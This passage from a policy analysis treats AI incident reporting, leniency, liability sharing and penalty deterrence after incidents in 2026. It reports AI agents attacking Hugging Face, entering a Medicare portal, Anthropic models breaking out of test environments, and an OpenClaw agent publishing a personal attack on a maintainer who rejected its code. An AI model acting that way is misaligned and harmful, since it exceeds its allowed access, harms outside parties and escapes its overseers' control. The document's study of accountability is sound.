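OpenAI knew about these rules before its agent entered the Medicare portal. Three weeks earlier, in May, it had published a framework explaining how its practices aligned with California's act and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026).

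### What twenty jurisdictions require

Outside the United States and China, most governments have weaker reporting rules than these, or none. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models. These were the EU and nineteen countries, including Australia, India, Brazil and the United Kingdom. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official legal texts and government guidance, using AI models for much of the extraction. They recorded each relevant provision separately. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded a "confirmed absence" to distinguish countries with no rule from countries they hadn't checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction.

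A review of twenty jurisdictions found 27 provisions that require or recommend some form of serious-incident reporting, 19 of which state no consequence for failing to report. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although two of them, France and Germany, are subject to EU law. Outside the EU, no binding duty to report serious incidents is currently in force for companies that build general-purpose models.

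The count of 19 partly reflects how little binding law exists, because many of the 27 provisions are guidance, which rarely comes with penalties. Schwab and colleagues also argue that nobody can enforce a duty in practice unless it has a recipient, a trigger, a time limit and a consequence. That is too strict about time limits. A regulator could enforce a duty to report without "undue delay" by persuading a court that 29 days was too long, although a missed 72-hour deadline would be easier to prove.

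The finding about borrowed duties is more useful for predicting which incidents will go unreported. Eight of the provisions send AI incidents through channels that governments built for reporting other things, such as data breaches, cyberattacks or money laundering. This has advantages, because the regulator already supervises the companies concerned and they know where to send a report. But the channels keep their original reporting criteria. If an AI incident involves no breach of personal data, no service outage and no suspicious payment, companies may have no duty to report it at all, however serious it is. The Medicare incident shows how that could happen, since the Australian government found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal details.

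Governments can fix this by changing what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises suspicion. India has added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that companies should report to its cyber agency within six hours. The approach is more limited in South Korea, where the reporting rule for AI incidents is voluntary and covers only financial companies, even though the country's general AI law could have included a reporting rule.

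None of the twenty has a body whose job is to compare reports from different companies. If the same fault caused a small incident at each of five developers, no official would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

### When it pays to report

Suppose that a developer has found a breach that nobody else knows about. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two American scholars of law and economics, modelled this kind of choice in 1994. If the developer reports, it pays a reduced sanction, R, for certain. If it stays silent, it pays the full sanction, S, but only if somebody finds out, which happens with probability p. A company that cares only about its average cost will report when

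R < p × S.

If the full sanction is 100 and the chance of detection is 20%, a developer that stays silent faces an average sanction of 20. The reduced sanction for reporting therefore has to be below 20. Halving the sanction would achieve nothing, since a developer that reported would face a certain 50.

Kaplow and Shavell show that such an offer need not weaken deterrence. If the reduced sanction is 19, a company deciding how much to spend on preventing breaches expects each one to cost it 19 instead of 20, so it has almost the same reason to be careful. The authority hears about every breach the company finds, where before it would have caught only a fifth, and it saves the expense of looking for the rest.

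Reputation changes the calculation. Suppose that bad publicity costs the developer an amount L whether it confesses or somebody exposes it. It will then report when

R + L < p × (S + L),

which is the same as R < pS − (1 − p)L. Publicity lowers the threshold because reporting makes that cost certain, while silence only risks it. With the same sanction and detection rate as before, a reputational cost of 10 brings the threshold down from 20 to 12. At 25 the threshold is zero, and above that even complete forgiveness is not enough. The table shows how the threshold moves if the two reputational costs differ or detection improves.

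| Case (full sanction 100) | Chance of detection | Reputational cost of reporting | Reputational cost if exposed | Reduced sanction must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputational cost | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Modest cost either way | 20% | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| High cost either way | 20% | 30 | 30 | No reduction is enough |
| Confidential report | 20% | 0 | 30 | 26 |
| Cover-up makes it worse | 20% | 10 | 50 | 20 |
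| Better detection | 50% | 30 | 30 | 35 |

In this model, confidentiality strongly encourages reporting, which is an argument for the public-records exemptions in California and New York. Better detection also encourages reporting, without keeping the public uninformed. Researchers, evaluators and protected whistleblowers are therefore useful even when they find nothing, because the possibility that they will makes it riskier not to report.

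A separate penalty for silence also raises the threshold, but only in proportion to the chance of detection. If that chance is 20%, New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation adds $200,000 to the average cost of saying nothing. That is less than 0.04% of annual revenue for a large developer, which the act defines as one with more than $500 million a year.

Some of OpenAI's conduct fits the model. Its agents' attack on Hugging Face was already public when the company traced it, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence. Nobody else knew about the Medicare incident, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to report it. It wrote to Australia six days after the researchers exposed the wiki episode, which may have made it expect other incidents to come out too. But the only evidence for this is the order of events, which also fits OpenAI's explanation that it was still investigating.

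The model is less able to explain why OpenAI told Australia. OpenAI faced no penalty there, and the news was certain to be embarrassing. With a 20% chance of detection, a company that cared only about its expected losses would confess only if exposure would damage its reputation more than five times as much as a confession. OpenAI may have believed that, or thought detection was much more likely. Its managers may also have thought that a government ought to know when someone has broken into its systems. Fines and discounts can influence a company that is weighing its losses, but a reporting system will get more reports if it also limits the harm to companies that report because they think they should.

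### Does leniency excuse harm?

Leniency means a reduced sanction for a party that promptly reports its own breach. Australian officials are to explore leniency for AI companies. India's policy documents go further. Under its AI governance guidelines, reports to a planned national incident database would carry no threat of penalty, and a separate report on AI in finance recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to companies that come forward. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions and found that the lack of a penalty was deliberate only in India.

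Leniency gives a company a reason to report only if staying silent would leave it worse off. If India penalises neither reporting nor silence, a company gains nothing by reporting and may suffer bad publicity. India's approach could work for companies that want to share what went wrong and fear only punishment, but it gives reluctant companies no new reason to report.

Critics object that leniency for developers who report misbehaviour excuses harm. If a developer's agent damages someone else's business, the developer can get a lighter penalty by promptly emailing the authority. The developer could even keep running dangerous tests, expecting that reporting any harm will keep the penalties low.

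This objection is largely right about full immunity. If reporting removes the whole sanction, a company that always reports risks only its reputation and any compensation it owes, so it will take less care. The objection is much weaker if reporting earns only a limited discount. In the example above, a company that reports pays 19 every time, which is almost as much as the average of 20 paid by a company that stays silent and is fined 100 one time in five. The discount also need not reduce what the company owes the victim, and an authority can refuse it to a company that reports late, leaves out important facts or keeps having the same kind of incident.

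Setting the discount is harder, because the authority rarely knows the chance of detection. If it guesses 20% and the true figure is 5%, a reduced sanction of 19 will attract nobody, since the expected sanction for staying silent is only 5. If the true figure is 50%, the authority waives most of the sanction for companies that would have reported for a much smaller discount. The developer knows better than the authority how well it has hidden an incident and how many of its staff are likely to talk.

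Leniency also can't get a developer to report incidents it hasn't found, and a badly designed rule can make such incidents more common. If a duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking very hard. New York's "reasonable belief" standard narrows this loophole but doesn't close it, because a company that never reads its logs will have no facts to base a belief on. A rule that rewards prompt reporting therefore needs a second rule requiring developers to log what their agents do and review those logs on a fixed schedule.

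## Who can be held responsible when several parties share control?

Complete logs can show what an AI agent did, but not which company should be held responsible. Several companies usually help build, test and run an agent, and each can often say truthfully that its part was small or that it couldn't have foreseen the result. Writers on accountability call this the problem of many hands. The law has ways to deal with it, most of which involve deciding who will pay before anything goes wrong. The amount the victim receives varies greatly between these approaches, especially when one of the companies has no money.

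### The problem of many hands

Responsibility is split among several parties because knowledge and control are split among them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens along an AI system's supply chain. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not what customers will use it for. The companies that adapt the model for a particular purpose often have less technical skill than the developer. The final user understands the task best but may never hear about the weaknesses, because suppliers keep them confidential or haven't noticed them. Some risks arise only when the parts of the system are combined, so no company could have found them by examining its own part.

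Anthropic's test incidents show that responsibility can be unclear even when only two companies are involved. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its models' three break-ins on a "misconfiguration" that left test environments connected to the internet. KultureGeek reported that the faulty set-up was at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner.

Anthropic could argue that it relied on Irregular, a specialist, to provide a sealed environment, and that the environment wasn't sealed. Irregular could reply that Anthropic's models broke in, and that Anthropic knew better than anyone what they could do. Both accounts could be true, and a victim who heard only one might conclude that it was suing the wrong company.

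Anthropic's side of the argument is weaker, though, because even if Irregular caused the connection, Anthropic had the means to discover what its models did with it. It found the breaches by reviewing its own test transcripts, but it began that review only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The earliest breach, in April, went undiscovered by Anthropic for about three months. Two of the three victims hadn't noticed anything.

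### Can there be nobody to blame?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements of people, software and institutions, nobody can be accountable "regardless of effort", because nobody involved can explain the conduct, accept judgement and bear the consequences, as accountability requires. They call this "constitutive AI unaccountability".

The study had three stages. The first was a literature review: a database search in March 2026 returned 472 papers, and screening these and following up citations produced a final set of 15. The second was a reanalysis of 27 interviews with AI professionals, originally collected for a broader project on accountability. Thirteen interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven worked on AI's social side. The third stage drew from this material 20 conditions that undermine accountability and turned each into a question, such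 as whether a specific person in the organisation answers for bad outcomes.

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues applied the 20 questions to one case, using three public sources. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers. One OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent had a human-seeming identity on several websites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case, but no sign of the other three: people deferring to the machine's judgement, claims that AI is too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

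The score of 17 is less striking than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues concede that it may partly reflect their choice of case, since they consider OpenClaw the most autonomous agentic system with public documentation. Some of the questions would also get the same answer for any AI agent. Two of these are whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person and whether it can understand or experience consequences, and even an agent run by a closely supervised bank would fail both. The evidence for a third condition, the lack of legal personhood, is that nobody pursued a legal remedy, which does not establish that the system lacks legal personhood.

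### Does assigning a duty in advance help?

Nguyen and colleagues use "regardless of effort" to mean regardless of effort within the existing arrangement. They accept that a different arrangement may make accountability possible, and that new rules, redesigned liability or realigned incentives could in principle resolve most of the conditions. They consider accountability permanently impossible only where it depends on capacities an AI system lacks, such as the ability to experience punishment. Even there, they say, governments can make people liable regardless of fault, or restrict the use of such systems.

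If a law had required anyone running an OpenClaw agent to register it and pay for any harm it did, the maintainer would have had someone to hold responsible. The agent would still have been incapable of remorse, but that would have mattered much less. One interviewee came close to this answer, remarking that people bitten by a dog sue its owner, not the dog. Dogs have no legal personhood either, but courts can deal with bites because the law already establishes when the owner must pay.

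Assigning someone a duty is useless if nobody can find them, and someone who wanted to stay hidden would not register. The law would then need to place a duty on a party that is easier to find, such as the website hosting the agent's account or the company supplying its model.

Paying for harm doesn't by itself meet Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires an explanation. The operator of an OpenClaw agent might not know why the agent wrote the attack, but it could explain its own precautions, including what access it gave the agent and how often it checked on it. An authority that wants to change how people run agents would find those answers more useful than an explanation of the agent's behaviour. The claim that some arrangements leave nobody to blame is therefore best read as a warning about arrangements in which nobody has yet assigned a duty.

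### What existing law settles

Existing law rules out blaming an AI agent that breaks into a company, but it does not settle how courts would divide the blame among the parties involved. On that second point, *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* (Stan, 2026) was right to say in August 2026 that nobody could yet tell who was liable. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) explains that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. In a 2024 case, Air Canada argued in effect that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer.

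Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official, argued at a congressional panel in October that the FTC's ban on unfair or deceptive practices could apply to companies that use AI. He said that lawyers would pursue the company rather than the model, and that the question would be how the company behaved (Keith 2026, *Panel*).

The Air Canada case was easy in one respect because the customer knew which company to pursue. When a developer, a deployer and a tester all contribute to a loss, a court also has to decide how much each owes.

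### Who pays for a $10 million loss?

Suppose a developer licenses a model to a software company, the deployer, which hires a tester to try out an agent before launch. The tester leaves the test connected to the internet, and the agent wrecks another firm's database, costing that firm $10 million. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, which knew the model tended to exceed its instructions and told nobody. It assigns 20% to the deployer, which gave the agent more access than it needed, and 30% to the tester. By then the tester is insolvent, with no assets or insurance. The example assumes the law allows compensation for this kind of loss, and it ignores legal costs.

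| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Tester pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, each pays its own share | $5m | $2m | $0 | $3m |
| Negligence, but the victim can prove only the tester's fault | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Joint and several liability, developer pays first | $8m | $2m | $0 | $0 |
| Joint and several liability, tester's share spread over the others | $7.14m | $2.86m | $0 | $0 |
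| Strict liability on the developer alone | $10m | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Duty to seal the test fixed on the tester | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10m |
| Duty to seal the test fixed on the developer | $10m | $0 | $0 | $0 |

To prove **negligence**, the victim must show that a company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. If the victim proves this against all three companies and each owes only its own share, the victim recovers $7 million. This is hard to prove because the evidence of the developer's silence is in the developer's own files. If the victim can prove only the tester's fault, it recovers nothing.

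Negligence also depends on what a company could have foreseen. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. Human supervision may not be a realistic precaution. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed supervision impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But after the incidents of 2026, a developer will find it much harder to claim that it could not have foreseen an agent leaving its test environment.

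**Strict liability** removes the need to prove carelessness. If it applies to the developer, the developer pays the whole $10 million. The most likely form is product liability, under which the victim must still show that the product was defective. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward, but this was not a final judgment. The proposed AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI systems are products by classifying them as such, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. It also matters which company is liable, because the victim would get nothing if strict liability fell only on the insolvent tester.

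Under **joint and several liability**, the victim can demand the full $10 million from any company that is already liable, whether for negligence or without fault. That company must then recover what it can from the others. If the developer pays, it gets $2 million back from the deployer and nothing from the tester, so it bears $8 million. The law may instead divide the tester's unpaid $3 million between the developer and the deployer in proportion to their fault.

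Joint and several liability can make a company pay for somebody else's mistake. The deployer, with 20% of the fault, might have to pay the whole $10 million and then pursue the developer for most of it, which is a real hardship for a small company. But somebody has to bear the tester's $3 million share, and the victim is the only party that had no connection with the test. The deployer chose the tester and could have checked its finances.

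**Duties fixed by role** reduce argument over what each company should have done. A law might require developers to disclose known weaknesses, deployers to limit an agent's access, and testers to confirm that a test is sealed off. The victim would need to show only that a company neglected its own duty and that the loss resulted. The table shows a simpler case in which the law fixes only the duty to seal the test, so what the victim recovers depends on who has that duty. Some legal duties are non-delegable, meaning a company remains liable even if it hires someone else to do the work. If the developer had a non-delegable duty to seal the test, the victim would recover the full loss even though the tester is insolvent.

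Responsibility can also fall on one person. British financial regulation makes individual senior managers responsible for parts of a firm's business. Florida's attorney general has tried to hold Sam Altman personally responsible by naming him in a lawsuit against OpenAI.

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, while leaving the regulated user primarily responsible. This is fair in principle, but a court would have to examine all four factors for every company in the chain, and the victim might have to pay for the inquiry.

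Which rule protects the victim best depends partly on which company goes bankrupt. If the developer went bankrupt and the other two survived, the victim would recover nothing under strict liability on the developer alone, $5 million under separate shares, and the full $10 million under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability is the only one of these rules that compensates the victim fully whichever company goes bankrupt, provided the victim can prove that at least one surviving company is liable.

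For tests that a developer commissions, it is probably best to give the developer a non-delegable duty to contain its models and to make anyone else at fault jointly and severally liable with it. Anthropic could not then avoid liability to the three organisations by blaming Irregular, though it could still seek reimbursement from Irregular. The rule would fit government evaluators less well, because a developer can't closely supervise an evaluator that is supposed to be independent of it.

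### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American hacking law, already lets victims sue over some damage by AI agents if they have lost at least $5,000. Mondaq suggests that the Act's provision on reckless damage could apply to a company that deliberately disables a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to an outside network. But that provision still requires the unauthorised access to be intentional, even if the damage is only reckless. Dickinson Wright observes that intent is hard to establish against a company that did not know its agent was breaking into anything.

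Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. Under the bill, operators (roughly, deployers) would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to stop either kind of violation.

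These duties are fixed by role, and the developer's looks much like negligence with criminal penalties. The knowledge requirement would be easy to satisfy when a company tests its model's hacking ability, because the company could hardly deny having reason to know that the model might hack. The dispute would be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

The operator's standard is less clear. Recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, so a court would have trouble applying it to the agent. Hawley's own account is easier to apply. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which would have the court judge the operator's decision.

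Testers don't clearly fit the role of developer or operator. A testing company that ran the agent itself would probably count as an operator, but one that only supplied the environment might be neither. Hawley's stated principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", offers little guidance on how to divide a loss among companies that jointly caused it.

The bill may never become law. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and most Republicans in Congress have prioritised competition with China. According to Keith, speakers at the October panel also warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent did something unlawful. The requirement for reasonable safeguards partly addresses this legal concern, since a developer that took sensible precautions would have a defence.

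### Contracts that make the customer responsible

At least one large provider was using its contracts to limit its liability while senators were proposing more liability for developers. The provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright, which does not name the provider. OpenClaw's licence goes further and disclaims all liability.

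Such terms affect the companies that agree to them. The firm with the wrecked database never signed the developer's contract, so it could still sue the developer. The deployer did sign, and a "solely responsible" term might prevent it from recovering anything from the developer. If the deployer had promised to reimburse the developer, which is called an indemnity, it could lose even more. The developer might pay the victim $10 million and then claim it all back from the deployer, which would bear the entire loss even though it was only 20% at fault. If the deployer couldn't pay, the developer would bear the loss despite its contract.

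There is a reasonable case for making customers responsible for their own choices, since a retailer that gives an agent access to its bank account creates a risk that the developer can't monitor. But half of the fault in the example came from the developer's failure to disclose a known weakness, which the deployer had no practical way to discover. If the contract makes the deployer liable for that half, the developer has less reason to disclose the next weakness. Customers may also have little choice about accepting the terms, because only a few companies supply the most capable models. Nguyen and colleagues include this kind of market power among their 20 conditions.

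Two proposals in Congress would restrict contract terms that limit liability. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would make terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). It would also make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to a harm. The AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

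If the AI Agent Accountability Act passed without a rule of this kind, a deployer could be liable as an operator and have no claim against the developer whose model caused the harm. A developer can make a customer reimburse it for damages, but the bill's criminal penalties would be harder to pass on because the developer's executives would have to serve any prison sentences themselves.

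## How large and how certain must a penalty be to change a developer's conduct?

A penalty deters a breach only if the developer expects to lose more from the breach than it gains. That depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of having to pay it, which falls whenever an incident goes unnoticed, a company keeps quiet or a court can't tell who was at fault. The civil penalties that California wants from OpenAI would be too small to deter it if violations are counted in the narrowest way. The largest fine available under the EU's AI Act could deter some breaches, but probably not the most profitable ones.

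### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. People offend when they expect to do better by it than by putting their time and resources into something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a sanction S, imposed with probability p, deters a breach when

p × S ≥ G,

where G is the gain from the breach. If skipping a safety check saves a developer $10 million, and one skipped check in five leads to a fine, the fine has to be at least $50 million.

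Delay weakens the threat, because money due in several years costs less than money due today. Economists allow for this with a discount factor, d, the present value of a dollar due in a year. For a fine due in t years, the condition becomes

p × dᵗ × S ≥ G.

If the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, d is about 0.91, and a fine paid after three years is worth only 75% of its face value today. The $50 million fine would have to rise to about $67 million to make up for the delay. Nagin points out in *Deterrence*, a review of research on crime and punishment, that delaying a fine always benefits the person who owes it, whereas someone facing another kind of punishment may sensibly want to get it over with.

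AI agents complicate the formula, because they sometimes misbehave even when the developer has been careful. A developer that might pay the fine anyway has less reason to spend money on precautions. What deters it is the difference that precautions make:

(p₁ − p₀) × S ≥ G,

where p₁ is the chance of a fine if the developer cuts corners and p₀ is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose that cutting corners raises the chance from 10% to 25%. A $600 million fine then discourages cutting corners by only $90 million, although the developer that does so faces an average fine of $150 million. If careful developers never had to pay, the whole $150 million would count.

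This is a reason to penalise missing precautions as well as bad outcomes. Reed and colleagues reach a similar position for a different reason. They argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective at managing risk when an AI system acts unpredictably, and that regulators will have to step in earlier.

### Does certainty matter more than size?

In the basic formula, doubling the chance of a fine has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker showed that this holds only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. For example, a 50% chance of a $100 million fine and a 5% chance of a $1 billion fine both cost $50 million on average. A company that likes risk would rather face the 5% chance, so the smaller, likelier fine deters it more. A company that worries about ruin would fear the $1 billion fine more. Developers could be of either kind. A start-up that has staked everything on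 its next model is already taking a large risk, while a division of a large listed company may have more to protect.

Research on individual offenders favours certainty. Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of what follows. Several of the studies behind this conclusion looked at sudden increases in severity:

- In Florida, offending barely fell when young people turned 18 and became liable to adult sentences.
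- In Richmond, Virginia, much longer prison sentences for gun crimes by people with felony records had no apparent effect.
- California's "three strikes" law did have an effect. Arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one, but the threat behind that reduction was 25 years or more in prison.

A randomised trial on unpaid court fines found that people responded much more strongly to a milder threat. The threat of a likely and imminent spell in jail, even a short one, gave them a powerful incentive to pay. Nagin infers that a punishment has to be unpleasant enough to matter, but that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

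This ranking may not carry over to companies. Nagin's evidence is about people, and mostly about prison. Someone who thinks mainly about next week may see little difference between nine years in prison and ten, but a company's accountants will notice the second $100 million as much as the first. Companies also have lawyers who can estimate the maximum fine and the chance of paying it. Severity may therefore matter more to a developer than to an individual offender.

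On the other hand, certainty may deter partly through what Nagin calls informal costs, such as the disapproval of friends and family. These can begin with the arrest, even if the eventual sentence is light. Similarly, a developer could lose customers when they hear about a breach.

There is less research on companies, and it gives little support to relying on punishment alone. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime to compare laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy and mixtures of these. Among the strategies used alone, only regulatory policy had a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. This doesn't show that fines are useless. Schell-Busey and colleagues complain that researchers define corporate crime inconsistently. Braithwaite's commentary on their work, *In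 Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), welcomes the number of useful studies they found but says that most of the tests have limits.

### What the penalties would cost a developer

California's complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation proved at trial, according to IBTimes UK. It names two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and leaves room to add up to 100 more. If the state proved one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be

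80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could instead count each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation, which would bring the total to $3.5 million. The state also alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, so the count could depend on how many people those statements reached. In 2022 a California appeals court approved penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The rate was only $1,250 a violation, but the courts had counted individual marketing communications, which came to roughly 240,000 violations.

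How violations are counted matters far more than the penalty for each one. In a separate lawsuit over ChatGPT, Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At that rate, 80 violations by each of two defendants would cost only $1.6 million.

The EU's maximum is much higher. The AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is higher. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

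Whether any of these sums would deter a developer depends on what it gains from the breach. Suppose that a developer with that $20 billion turnover can spend four weeks securing its test environment, or skip the work and release its new model four weeks sooner. The following assumptions are invented for the illustration:

- A lead over its rivals raises the developer's sales by 10%.
- Half of the extra revenue is profit.
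- A developer that skips the work has a one-in-four chance of paying a penalty, and a careful one has none.
- The penalty arrives two years later, and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year.

Sales of $20 billion a year are about $385 million a week, so if the lead raises sales by 10%, it adds $38.5 million a week in revenue. Over four weeks it adds $154 million, of which $77 million is profit. If the new customers stay and sales remain 10% higher for a whole year, the profit is $1 billion. Each dollar of penalty costs the developer an average of 0.25 × 0.826, or about 21 cents, in today's money.

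| Penalty | Face value | Average cost today | Deters a $77 million gain? | Deters a $1 billion gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 80 incidents | $400,000 | $83,000 | No | No |
| California, 700 agents | $3.5 million | $723,000 | No | No |
| California, 1 million misled users | $5 billion | $1.03 billion | Yes | Yes, narrowly |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $124 million | Yes | No |

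The California rows assume two defendants and the full $2,500 per violation. The third of these rows shows how much the total depends on how violations are counted, and a judge would be unlikely to award anything close to that amount.

Besides any penalty, a developer that commits a breach may have to pay legal fees and compensation, and the publicity could wipe out the extra sales. For a company that fears these losses, adding a modest fine may be enough to change its conduct. But the one-in-four chance is a high estimate, because by early December 2026 none of the governments that responded to the year's incidents had fined a developer over them.

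### Where fines fail

A fine can't take more than a company has. Steven Shavell described this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The insolvent tester in the previous section left the victim uncompensated, and Shavell argued that a company in that position also has too little reason to be careful beforehand.

Suppose a testing company has $50 million in assets, and its careless set-up has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so a precaution that costs $2 million and removes the risk is well worth taking. But the company can lose no more than $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. It saves money by leaving out the precaution, and a bigger fine would make no difference. The largest developers have much more to lose, so they face this problem mainly with catastrophes. It is more common among small companies that test models or build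 products on them. A rule that requires the precaution in advance avoids the problem if somebody checks, because checking doesn't depend on what the company could pay after an accident.

Even a company that can pay may gain more from a breach than the largest fine the law allows. To deter the $1 billion gain above, the penalty would have to be about $4.8 billion, or 24% of turnover. The EU's $600 million fine would be too small even if better detection made it certain. Paid two years later, it would cost the developer $496 million in today's money, about half of what it gained.

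The EU's cap is also based on the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion in a year, the maximum fine is still $600 million, or 1.5% of its current turnover. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and hardly any sales would face a maximum of €15 million.

Becker's model seems to support raising the cap. Catching offenders takes staff and money, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. But Becker noted that judges or juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh, in which case a larger penalty (S) lowers the probability of conviction (p).

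Regulators face the same resistance when they respond to an isolated failure. If only one breach in four leads to a fine, each fine has to be four times the gain to make up for the breaches that go unpunished. A fined company can complain, with some justice, that it is paying more because others were not caught. A regulator that has seen only one incident may also be unable to tell whether the developer was reckless or unlucky. A $600 million fine for the Medicare breach, which did little direct harm, would have been very hard to defend, even if it took that much to make the next developer careful.

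Catching very few offenders has another drawback. An authority learns something about how agents get out of control from each investigation, so if it relied on rare, enormous fines, it would learn this only occasionally.

### Surrendered profits and court orders

California wants civil penalties, injunctions and an order making OpenAI give up any profits from practices the attorney general considers risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). For a company of OpenAI's size, the injunctions and the lost profits could matter much more than civil penalties of $2,500 a violation.

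Lawyers call the surrender of profits disgorgement. Its great advantage is that it grows with the gain, so a very profitable breach can't outrun it as it can a fixed cap. But it isn't a sufficient deterrent by itself. A developer that keeps the gain when nobody catches it, and only hands it back when somebody does, loses p × G on average, which is less than G unless detection is certain. To deter the breach, the court has to add a penalty F, so that

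p × (G + F) ≥ G, or F ≥ G × (1 − p) / p.

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the extra penalty must be at least three times the gain. For the $77 million lead, that is $231 million on top of the $77 million.

Measuring the gain is also hard. A court would have to decide how much of a developer's revenue came from careless testing and how much from having a good model. A developer that spends more than it earns may have no profit to surrender. Its gain might instead be what it learned from the tests, or a higher valuation in its next funding round, and a court can't easily take away either.

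An injunction avoids this measurement, because the court tells the company what to do without setting the penalty for disobedience in advance. If the company disobeys, the court can hold it in contempt and impose fines that increase every day until it complies. A second breach should also be more likely to lead to a sanction than the first, since the court and the attorney general now know what to look for.

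An order can also take time away from a developer, and time may be what it gained from the breach. If a judge makes the developer in the example do the four weeks of security work before its next release, it loses at least part of the lead it got by skipping the work. The judge doesn't need to know whether that lead was worth $77 million or $1 billion. But an order issued after the release may be too late to affect the lead, and a developer that expects nothing worse than an injunction has a strong incentive to keep skipping required work until it gets one.

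### Will the authority go through with it?

A government wants developers to believe that it will punish a breach. But once a breach has happened, punishment cannot undo the harm and may create new problems. The company might build its next data centre elsewhere, stop giving officials early access to its models, or complain to its own government. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a threat that was best to make before the breach is no longer best to carry out.

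Suppose that a heavy fine would cost a country $2 billion in lost investment, and that its government values the fine and the warning to other developers at $1 billion (both figures are invented). After a breach, the government is $1 billion better off if it doesn't impose the fine. A developer that can work this out will ignore the threat, even if it is certain to get caught. The p in the deterrence condition therefore has to include the chance that the government follows through. If officials detect half of all breaches and penalise half of those, p is 25%.

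OpenAI's involvement in the data centre outside Sydney gave Australia a reason of this kind to be lenient in 2026. The police didn't investigate the Medicare breach, but that doesn't prove the investment influenced them, because the small amount of harm is an ordinary reason to drop a matter. Still, the outcome would give another developer little to fear.

Britain has a similar weakness because developers can decline government testing of their models, as Anthropic did in September. A government that relies on voluntary access has to consider whether fining a developer would end that access. This would be less of a concern if testing were compulsory.

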